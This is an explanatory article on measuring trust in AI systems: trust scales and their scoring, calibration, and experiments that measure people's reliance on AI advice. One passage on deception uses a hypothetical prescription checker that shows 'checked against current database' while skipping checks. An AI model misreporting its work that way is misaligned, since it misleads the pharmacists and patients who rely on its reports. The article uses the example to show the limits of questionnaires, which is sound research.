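# Measuring trust in deployed AI systems

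## What it means to trust an AI system, and whose trust is measured

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, experiments that record what people do with a system's advice, opinion polls, and records from systems in daily use. Before today's AI, psychologists and engineers asked operators how much they trusted autopilots, ship navigation systems and automatic factory controllers, and they took much of their vocabulary from research on trust between people at work. Organisations that deploy AI increasingly record trust as an outcome of deployment, alongside safety and compliance, so it matters exactly what a trust score measures.

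### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary of trust comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The paper separates this willingness from its causes and its results. The causes are a person's general readiness to trust and their impression of the other party's ability, benevolence (wishing the person well, profit aside) and integrity (holding to principles that the person finds acceptable). The result is taking a risk, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee. A person takes the risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, and the outcome then changes their impression of the other party.

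Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) applies the idea to machines. It describes a sequence in which beliefs about a system form an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour. The paper separates the two because an operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, and a researcher who looks only at the behaviour will record a lack of trust. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill can distort the record in the same way. Mayer and colleagues also exclude the act itself from trust, but the willingness they describe is a step closer to action than Lee and See's attitude, a difference that matters when wording a questionnaire.

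Lee and See also replaced the three human qualities with things people can learn about a machine: its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose takes the place of benevolence because a machine such as a pump controller feels no goodwill, so the operator is in effect judging the designers. Trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on only one.

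A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties, such as accuracy and integrity, that would justify trusting it. Psychologists often use the same word for a person's impression of those properties. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two as actual and perceived trustworthiness. Developers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program people's impressions of it, because people form those from whatever cues they have, some of them irrelevant.

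Reliance is acting on a system's output, and it is distinct from both trust and trustworthiness. Suppose a navigation app's maps of a city are years out of date. One visitor suspects this but follows the directions anyway, because she has no other map and an appointment to keep. She relies on the app without trusting it, and it does not deserve her trust. Another visitor thinks the app is excellent but has left his phone at the hotel, so he finds his way by street signs. He trusts an untrustworthy app and does not rely on it. Then the company corrects the maps. The app now deserves trust, but a resident who remembers its old mistakes neither trusts it nor uses it.

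Some philosophers argue that "trust in AI" is a misleading name for reliance, because genuine trust needs a trustee that can act from goodwill or answer to a commitment, and a machine can do neither. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust gives this view some support, since it covers only a party whom the person perceives as acting with volition. By that definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. For measurement, though, the person's perception is what matters. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say that they trusted an AI, but not that they trusted the moon. Even if the philosophers are right about machines, people will still hold this attitude, act on it and sometimes be harmed as a result.

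### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. They also define resolution, which is how much people's trust changes with the system's capability. If people rate a tool that is right 95% of the time at 5 out of 7, and one that is right 60% of the time at 4.8, resolution is poor, even though each rating might seem reasonable by itself. Their third term, specificity, is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A writer might be right to trust a chatbot with grammar but not with citations, and a single trust score for the chatbot would not show the difference.

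The graph is hard to use literally because points on a rating scale can't be converted into percentages of correct answers. A single measurement of trust and one of capability can therefore rarely show whether a system falls on the diagonal. A researcher can more easily check whether trust changes when capability does.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two errors that calibration guards against. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undercut the controllers' potential benefit.

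Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which are often frequent because designers overlook how rare the danger is. In a hypothetical system, a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 2% of healthy checks. In 1,000 checks it will sound about 21 times, and about 20 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm has judged the odds correctly but will still miss the fault. Errors can also start with designers and managers, who commit what Parasuraman and Riley call "abuse" when they automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. This makes the operator's job a by-product of the automation, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

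Researchers who study AI advice apply the same two errors to single decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, because someone who correctly believes that a system is right nine times in ten may accept all its advice, including the tenth that is wrong.

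Raees and Papangelis fault a person who accepts all of a system's advice, because they consider blanket acceptance mere compliance, however good the results. Lee and See report a more forgiving view, in which a person who weighs the effort of checking against the likelihood of failure will sometimes miss a failure and still have behaved sensibly. Whether the person did anything wrong depends largely on whether they had any way to tell the bad advice from the good.

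### What people say and what they do

Perceived trust is the trust people say they have in a system, usually reported on a rating scale. Demonstrated trust is the trust an observer infers from their behavior, such as whether they take the system's advice, hand a task over to it or leave it unmonitored.

People's stated trust in an AI system can be higher or lower than their reliance on it would suggest. In research that Lee and See review, people said they preferred automated aids, yet they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. In a cross-cultural study by Everett and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. A company that had only the trust ratings from that study would underestimate the AI's influence.

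People's behavior is a better guide to what will happen than their attitude toward an AI system, because the system's advice does good or harm when people act on it. But behavior is a weaker guide to what they think of the system. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when someone else would punish a betrayal or when they have no alternative. Employees whose firm requires an AI tool will use it heavily whatever they think of it. People's confidence in their own ability also affects how much they rely on a system. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid that Lee and See cite, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were more confident, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

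Mayer and colleagues therefore wanted to measure the willingness with a survey and the risk taken by observing behaviour. They proposed scoring monitoring in reverse, since a person who keeps checking has risked less. By that rule, a developer who accepts every suggestion from a coding assistant and then tests each line has shown less trust than the acceptance rate implies.

### Users, operators and the public

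According to Mayer and colleagues, the circumstances that determine what trust leads to include the stakes, the balance of power and the available alternatives. These differ sharply between an AI system's users, its operators and the public. Users choose the system for their own purposes. Operators, such as clinicians, safety drivers and software developers, work with it or supervise it as part of their job. The public lives with its effects. In a trial of a self-driving taxi, for example, the passenger is a user, the safety driver is an operator, and nearby pedestrians are members of the public.

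| | Passenger (user) | Safety driver (operator) | Pedestrian (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can observe | The rides they take | Many hours of driving, near misses included | A passing car, and whatever the news reports |
| What they risk | Injury or a late arrival | Injury, blame and perhaps the job | Injury, with no ride in return |
| Whether they can refuse | Yes, by taking another taxi | For a moment, by taking the wheel; altogether, only by giving up the work | Hardly, short of staying off the street |

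The safety driver has the most evidence about the car, so the driver's opinion is well informed. But the driver can't easily quit, so hours in the car are almost no evidence of trust. Passengers who lose trust can leave, and Lee and See note that people who do not use a system learn little that might change their minds. A survey of current passengers will therefore tend to miss the most distrustful.

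Pedestrians' trust is even harder to measure. Bystanders have taken no advice from the system and delegated no task to it, so there is no reliance to observe, and what trust they have rests largely on reputation. They can still be harmed when others rely on the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines over-reliance on automated systems and counts "innocent bystanders" as well as users among those harmed, in cases that range from false legal accusations to death.

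The groups can also want different things. Everett and colleagues report that people place more trust in self-driving cars that protect them as passengers than in cars that protect pedestrians, so a design change could raise trust among a taxi's passengers and lower it among pedestrians. Mayer and colleagues considered the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete without "to do what?" For a deployed AI system, one must also specify who is answering, and an average across the three groups would not describe any of them.

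### Trust as an outcome of deployment

Higher trust in an AI system is not always better, whereas fewer injuries or rule breaches are. Suppose a hospital updates a diagnostic tool and clinicians' average trust in it rises from 60 to 75 out of 100. If the update halved the tool's errors, the clinicians may have noticed the improvement. If it only made the tool's wording more confident, they have become more willing to accept the same mistakes. A fall in trust can also be good, if the tool has got worse and people have realised it.

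Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better. They cite studies in which over-trust caused harm in making risky financial decisions, identifying food and telling enemy combatants from civilians. They argue that whether an AI system deserves trust matters more than whether people trust it. That seems right, though a trustworthy system helps no one if nobody trusts it enough to use it.

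A trust score depends partly on when it is measured. Lee and See report that trust declines and recovers gradually after a fault, and that people who first meet a system when it is unreliable continue to trust it less after it improves. In one experiment, by contrast, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. A score from the first week may therefore reflect what users were told about the system more than how it performs.

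### Trust manipulation

Trust manipulation means raising trust, intentionally or not, by means that do not depend on the system being trustworthy. Lee and See mention research on warning systems, where people tend to respond more slowly after false alarms. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this delay, although the alarms were no more reliable than before. A colleague who passes on such a rumour may sincerely believe it, but it is still manipulation on this definition, because the rumour would work just as well for a worse alarm. Everett and colleagues describe a possible commercial counterpart, in which developers misuse badges or certificates for "trustworthy" AI to win trust that their products have not earned, much as some companies exaggerate how green their products are.

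If engineers repair the same alarm so that it goes off falsely half as often, and the operators notice over the following weeks, this is clearly not manipulation. Their trust rises because the alarm is better, and if the repair had failed, they would have had no improvement to notice. Many everyday design choices, such as a warmer tone of voice or a friendlier name, fall between the rumour and the repair, and people disagree about which of them count as manipulation.

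## Questionnaires that ask users and operators about their trust

The most direct way to measure an attitude such as trust is to ask people about it. A trust scale is a questionnaire that asks about trust several times in different words and combines the answers into a score. Each question or statement is called an item. Scales have several items because people can interpret the same wording differently. One pharmacist might take "The system is dependable" to be about crashes, and another to be about wrong answers. Averaging over many items reduces the effect of such misreadings on the score.

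A good scale is reliable, meaning its results are consistent, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. A scale can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading whatever the temperature.

### Building the Trust in Automation Scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which appeared in a US Air Force report and then as a journal article in 2000. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) started from the words that people associate with trust, whereas earlier researchers had based their questionnaires on their own theories of trust.

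Seven graduate students in linguistics and English sorted 138 words by whether they related to trust, and supplied more words in their own descriptions of it. Dropping irrelevant and ambiguous words left 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people rated how similar the 30 highest-rated words were to each other, in pairs such as "love" and "sneaky". Only ten of these 30 people made their ratings with automated systems in mind.

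The team used cluster analysis, which groups words that people rate as similar, to find 12 groups for automation, and wrote a statement for each. "Cruel" and "harm" became "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome". "The system is reliable" represented a group that included reliability, promise, honesty, friendship and love.

Nobody in these experiments rated an actual system. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and left its validation to later work, but by 2019 at least 100 reports had used it unaltered, according to *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019). The scale scores 46% on the checklist of the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue that grades questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. The original paper has no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity, and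 the database's reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

### Scoring one respondent

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust, so the scorer reverses them by subtracting the answer from 8. Suppose a hospital pharmacist works with an AI system that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and she answers as follows:

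| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 3 | 5 |
| 4. I am wary of the system | 5 | 3 |
| 5. The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 2 | 6 |
| 6. I am confident in the system | 5 | 5 |
| 7. The system provides security | 4 | 4 |
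| 8. The system has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. The system is dependable | 6 | 6 |
| 10. The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| 11. I can trust the system | 5 | 5 |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | 7 | 7 |

Her points add up to 64, and dividing by 12 gives a trust score of 5.33. If the scorer forgot to reverse the first five answers, her score would be 4.17. Reverse-scored items also reduce the distortion caused by people who agree with everything. Someone who circles 6 for every item scores 4.33 instead of 6.

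The average doesn't show a hospital that the pharmacist is fairly wary of the system even though she finds it dependable. The hospital may want her to be wary, since part of her job is to catch the system's mistakes, but her wariness lowers her score. If she stopped being wary altogether, the score would rise to 5.67.

Familiarity with the system also raises the score. A colleague who shares all her opinions but started yesterday, and so answers 1 to the last statement, scores 4.83. The students in the first experiment rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it. People in the second experiment did rank it among the five words most related to trust in automated systems. Still, a hospital that tracked the average score over a year could see it rise simply because staff had got used to the software.

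### Testing the scale on AI

McGrath and colleagues (2025) ran many of the missing tests in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. For each of two studies, they recruited 270 Americans from an online panel and gave each person a short description of someone using an AI application. In the first study, the application was a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app, and it performed either well or badly. The second study varied whether the system operated fairly and in line with the user's goals (its integrity), and replaced the medical app with one for booking flights.

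The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far people's answers to the different items agree. In its standardised form,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha was 0.94 in both studies, which for 12 items implies an average correlation of about 0.57. Because alpha also rises with the number of items, a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if it measures two or three different things.

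The scale was sensitive to differences in both performance and integrity. Cohen's d, a common measure of such differences, is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For good against bad performance, d was 1.6 for the car and 1.9 for both the booking app and the virtual assistant. For high against low integrity, it was 1.6 for the car, 1.5 for the booking app and 2.5 for the virtual assistant. These are very large effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.6 means the average reader of the favourable version scored higher than about 95% of those who read the unfavourable one.

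McGrath and colleagues also examined the scale's factor structure, meaning which items people tend to answer alike, and found one group of items expressing distrust and another expressing trust. "I am wary of the system" fitted both groups in the first study and fitted better with distrust in the second. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, because the words people linked most strongly to trust were the ones they linked least to distrust (a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems). But that correlation is about the meanings of words, so one person might still both trust and distrust the same system, as the pharmacist seems to. McGrath and colleagues also could not rule out that the two groups were an artefact of negative wording. A cautious researcher can report both averages, which for the pharmacist are 5.29 for trust and 2.6 for distrust.

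A questionnaire has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of related things. People with a general tendency to trust machines scored higher, although in the first study this held consistently only when the system performed well. A general tendency to trust other people mostly made no difference to scores. This is surprising because many theories of trust in automation include a general readiness to trust without specifying whether it concerns people or machines.

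A trust score has predictive validity if it predicts what it should, in this case whether people intended to use the system. McGrath and colleagues first predicted intentions from people's age, gender and education, then added, in order, their general tendencies to trust, the version of the vignette they had read, and their trust score. The full model explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions for every application. In the integrity study, the model without the trust score explained between 30% and 55%.

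That figure probably makes the scale look better than it is. Participants gave their intentions straight after their trust ratings, also on a seven-point scale, and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close to a paraphrase of "I can trust the system", so a wish to be consistent may have brought the two sets of answers closer together. Participants also never used the systems. The vignettes showed them whether the system performed well or acted fairly, whereas a real user has to work this out. The studies therefore show that the scale detects differences that people know about. Jian and colleagues had proposed a harder test, in which people operate a system while its quality degrades and the researcher checks whether their reliance and their ratings fall together.

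The team also produced a three-item short form for when 12 questions would interrupt the work too much. It keeps only statements 6, 10 and 11 of the full scale, on confidence, reliability and trust, and replaces "the system" with "the AI assistant". In two further vignette studies, of 182 and 180 people, it predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. It also distinguished high from low integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so respondents are answering almost the same question three times. That makes the short form useful for tracking trust over a working day. However, because it has no distrust items, it would not measure the pharmacist's wariness, and nothing would offset the high score of someone who circles 6 for every statement.

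### Scales for moral trust and health advice

The Trust in Automation Scale mixes statements about competence with statements about morals, and a single average cannot separate them. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed for robots, scores the two separately. Respondents rate how well various words describe the machine. Words about reliability and competence measure performance trust, and words about ethics, sincerity and benevolence measure moral trust. Respondents can also mark a word as not fitting, so they don't have to rate a machine on a trait that doesn't apply to it. A shopping assistant that finds products quickly but steers people towards the expensive ones might score 6 for performance and 2 for morals, while a clumsy but honest rival with the same overall average might score 2 and 6.

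Other researchers also ask about the people who develop the system. Körber's 19-item questionnaire of 2019, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy". This statement is closer to what Lee and See meant by trust in a machine's purpose.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, measure trust in a single piece of advice. They argue that most trust scales measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust, because the items are about what the system is like and not whether the person is willing to follow it. Their own items include "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" and "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 60 candidate items, cut these to 28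 with automated analysis, and asked ten experts to judge which were relevant. This left five items for trust and five for distrust, which 30 members of the public checked for clarity.

In the main test, 385 people in the UK read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home. They then read advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. The AI disagreed with the first choice of 146 people, so the researchers could see which of them switched. TAIGHA's trust score correlated with switching at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the Trust in Automation Scale. The scores therefore account for about 12% and 6% of the variation in switching (the squares of the correlations). Both figures are far below the 70% for intentions, though the two studies are not directly comparable.

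Kopka and colleagues see the higher correlation as an advantage of asking about a specific use. They may be right, but with only 146 people the margins of error overlap widely (0.20 to 0.49 for TAIGHA, 0.09 to 0.39 for the older scale). People also rated the advice after deciding whether to take it, and someone who has just changed their mind because of an AI has a reason to say they feel good about relying on it. TAIGHA's questions about reliance give them more opportunity to say this than questions about the system's integrity would. Measuring trust before the decision would be a better test.

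### How much trust is enough

None of these scores shows whether someone trusts a system too much. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues tried to supply a guide for the Human-Computer Trust Scale in *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). The scale's nine items cover a system's competence, its benevolence, the risk of using it and the legal and technical protections around it. Respondents answer each item from 1 to 5, and the scorer reverses the scores for the two items about risk.

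The researchers showed 711 people a video about facial recognition for policing, and 227 people a video about paying with one's face. Each person completed the scale and also chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers merged descriptions whose scores they could not tell apart, which left four groups. They used the scores of the least and most trusting groups to set boundaries. They call a score of 2.30 or below undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate, and 3.61 or above overtrust.

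These boundaries depend on the researchers' prior assumption that moderate to fairly high trust is generally right and that both extremes are a warning sign. They did not measure how well either system worked, so the ranges cannot show whether anyone's trust was calibrated. Suppose a woman answers 4 to all seven favourable items about a payment system. If she also answers 4 to the two risk items, she scores 3.56, which counts as adequate trust. If she answers 2 to them because she thinks the system is fairly safe, she scores 4.0, which counts as overtrust even if she is right.

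Beltrão and colleagues say that the ranges are not norms and that researchers should interpret them in context. The ranges can still help an organisation decide which results to look into first, but writing "between 2.31 and 3.60" into a contract as an AI supplier's target would be a mistake.

### Differences in scores that are not differences in trust

The number of competing scales makes it hard to compare studies. If one hospital reports that its clinicians' trust is 70 out of 100 and another reports 60, the difference may only mean that they used different questionnaires. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that counted 30 scales, as well as a great many single questions that researchers had made up for their own studies. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found that 13 gave no clear definition of trust. Nearly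 all of the 45 covered qualities such as competence, but only 24 covered emotional ones such as care. The variety is still growing, and *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) coded 263 trust items from 63 studies published since 2023.

Single questions can track trust as it changes. In an experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid and marked their trust on a line after each of 40 rounds. Using the 12-item scale after each round would have required 480 answers per person, and a questionnaire at the end would have missed the rises and falls in trust. But a researcher cannot check the consistency of one answer from one occasion, or tell whether it refers to the system's competence or its honesty. National polls that ask about trust in a single question have the same problem.

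The wording and order of the items also matter. Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the Trust in Automation Scale skews responses towards the positive end. The standard form puts all five distrust statements first, so people consider deception and harm before they rate their confidence, which might shift their later answers in either direction. Wilson, Srite and Loiacono (2017) point out in *A Call for Item-ordering Transparency in Online IS Survey Administration* that online surveys can remove several sources of bias by shuffling the items for each person. Researchers also reword scales to suit their own systems, often by replacing "the system" with a more specific term. Gutzwiller, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* that such changes can easily undermine a validated scale. Researchers can't know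 the effect of even a small change, such as from "the system" to "the AI assistant", until they test it.

Translation adds another difficulty. Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of trust give the same answers whatever their language or culture. If the nearest word for "wary" in some language suggests sensible caution, its speakers might agree with that statement more readily and score lower without being any less trusting. Beltrão and colleagues report that earlier work found partial invariance across countries for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, so some of its items are more comparable across countries than others. One item is about whether protections "provided by the government" make the respondent feel safe, so a low national average on it could reflect distrust of the government more than of the machine. Kopka and colleagues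 have not yet tested TAIGHA outside the UK or in any language but English.

### Why a scale cannot detect a successful deception

The Trust in Automation Scale includes two statements directly about dishonesty, "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". People can report only the deception they have noticed or suspect, so low agreement with these statements does not show that a product is honest.

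If two systems are equally dishonest, the one that hides it better will get the higher trust score. Suppose the pharmacist's system displays "checked against current database" on every prescription, but skips the check whenever the database is slow to respond. She can't see this, so she sincerely answers 2 and 1, and her score is 5.33, the same as if the system had made every check. When an audit uncovers the skipped checks six months later and she learns of them, her score drops sharply, even though the supplier may have fixed the fault by then.

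The items about reliability and confidence do not help, because the same false message that hid the skipped checks also made the system look dependable. A more reliable questionnaire would not help either, because a thousand pharmacists who had all seen that message would give consistent but mistaken answers. Kopka and colleagues think that people who get health advice from an AI may be unable to answer the "underhanded" item meaningfully, because they cannot see how the AI reached its conclusion. Users may also agree with the item when the system is honest, because they take an ordinary mistake for deception.

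To find this kind of deception, a hospital would have to compare what staff believe with what the system did. It could ask the pharmacist what share of prescriptions the system checked that week, then look at the system's logs. If she says "all of them" and the logs show 80%, she has a false belief that none of the 12 items would have revealed.

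## Experiments that infer trust from what people do

An experiment can reveal misplaced trust that a questionnaire would miss, because the researcher knows which advice is wrong and can observe whether people follow it. But these experiments measure reliance, and the evidence that reliance indicates trust is fairly weak.

### Answering before and after the advice

In most of these experiments, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from each other. They call it the judge-advisor framework because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

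*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used the design with 223 dermatologists. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, the AI's suggestion appeared next to it, and the doctor could move the slider. The researchers had set up the AI to misclassify five randomly chosen images. They told the doctors that it was 80% accurate, but not which suggestions were wrong.

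The second answer would be hard to interpret without the first. A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion straight away and agrees with it might have reached the same conclusion alone. But the design is somewhat artificial, because few people at work write down their own answer before they look at the AI's. Someone who has just committed to an answer may also think harder about the advice than usual, or resist it more.

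### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the two disagreed at first.

The agreement fraction is high whenever both the person and the AI are good at the task, even if the person never looks at the advice. The switch fraction avoids this problem, but people also change their minds for no particular reason, especially when they were guessing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, allowed for this by asking people how confident they were in their first answer, from 0 to 1. They took the probability that a person with confidence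 c would switch by chance to be

(1 − c) / 2

Someone who is certain would never switch by chance, and someone with no idea would switch half the time. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence on the key question was 21%, so the formula predicts that about 40% would have switched by chance. Only switching above that rate is evidence that the adviser influenced them.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

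weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a dermatologist rates a lesion at 40, sees that the AI rates it at 80, and moves to 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her rating and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. Ignoring the advice scores 0, adopting it scores 1, and moving away from it gives a negative score. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would give her a score of 4.) The measure is unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 78, sees 80 and settles on 84 scores 3, although he moved only 6 points. Küper and colleagues limited such distortions by capping scores at 1 and −1.

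### Telling good advice from bad

Agreement, switching and the weight of advice don't account for whether the advice was right, but two newer measures do. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

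Suppose two groups of clerks judge whether 100 invoices are genuine, with advice from the same AI. Both groups give the same first answers, which are right for 70 invoices. The AI is right about 80. The table shows how often each group's final answer matches the AI's.

| First answer and advice | Invoices | Group A matches the AI | Group B matches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
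| Only the AI right | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the clerks right | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 94 |

The measures work out as follows:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 94/100 = 94% | 94/100 = 94% |
| Switch fraction | 24/30 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 16/20 = 80% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 2/10 = 20% | 6/10 = 60% |
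| Right in the end | 78 | 86 |

Group B did better than either the clerks or the AI would have done alone, while group A would have got two more invoices right by accepting all of the AI's advice. A company that recorded only agreement or switching would think the two groups used the AI equally well.

The two reliance ratios also show what went wrong in group A. A clerk who switches in a fixed share of disagreements, say 80%, without considering who is right will have a relative AI reliance of about 80% and a relative self-reliance of about 20%. The two will add up to about 100% whatever share she picks. Group A's ratios add up to exactly 100% and group B's to 160%, so group A's clerks were no more likely to follow good advice than bad, but group B's were. Neither ratio is much use alone, since a clerk who always obeys the AI has a perfect relative AI reliance, and one who always ignores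 it has a perfect relative self-reliance.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are harder to compare between studies, because researchers calculate them differently. Group A ended up with the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, which could be called 90% over-reliance. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only right answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides by all the initial disagreements. That gives 8/30, or 27%. For group B, the two methods give 70% and 13%. Much of the gap comes from the ten invoices that both the clerks and the AI got wrong, where the clerks accepted bad advice but would have made the same mistake without it. Under-reliance also depends on the calculation. Group A rejected four of the AI's 80 right answers, which is 5% of the good advice but 13% of the initial disagreements.

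### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists rarely changed their minds. In the 1,384 cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the right answer only 139 times, a relative AI reliance of 10%. In the 569 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor stayed right 487 times, a relative self-reliance of 86%. The doctors' accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, even though the AI was right 79% of the time.

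The doctors kept most of their right answers because they rarely changed any answer, right or wrong. Their relative self-reliance of 86% is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, and the two ratios add up to only 96%, slightly less than the clerk who switches indiscriminately would score. The doctors adopted 82 mistakes from the AI and missed 1,245 chances to correct their own, so under-reliance led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance.

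The scoring may have made the doctors look a little less discerning than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a doctor who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion was scored as abandoning a right answer, even if he still leaned towards cancer. Measured by weight of advice, the doctors relied slightly more on right suggestions than on wrong ones. They also judged pictures in an online study, with no patient to examine, and might behave differently in a clinic.

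### What 22 experiments measured

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments from 729 search results, most of them published from 2023 to 2025. They left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 probably treat appropriate reliance more carefully than the field as a whole does. Even so, the studies measure different things.

Ten of them use what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's advice and the final decision, not the person's initial judgment. Another ten use the appropriateness view, which uses relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. This view excludes cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong, because the person had nothing to choose between.

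The remaining two take the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions. Each of the eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer has its own name. Some of the names are confusing. For example, a clerk who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance" in this view, but appropriate reliance in the traditional view.

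The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13, relative AI reliance in ten, relative self-reliance in nine, and under-reliance, agreement and switching in eight each. Raees and Papangelis think researchers pay too little attention to under-reliance. The dermatologists' results support this view, because measuring only over-reliance would have suggested that these doctors used the AI well.

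Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI had mixed results. The review counts seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Second opinions helped, and so did "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing takes effort. A poor first impression of the AI made reliance less appropriate.

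Showing people explanations or the AI's uncertainty mostly made no difference. Sometimes an explanation seems to make people switch to the AI's answer more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on adherence did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

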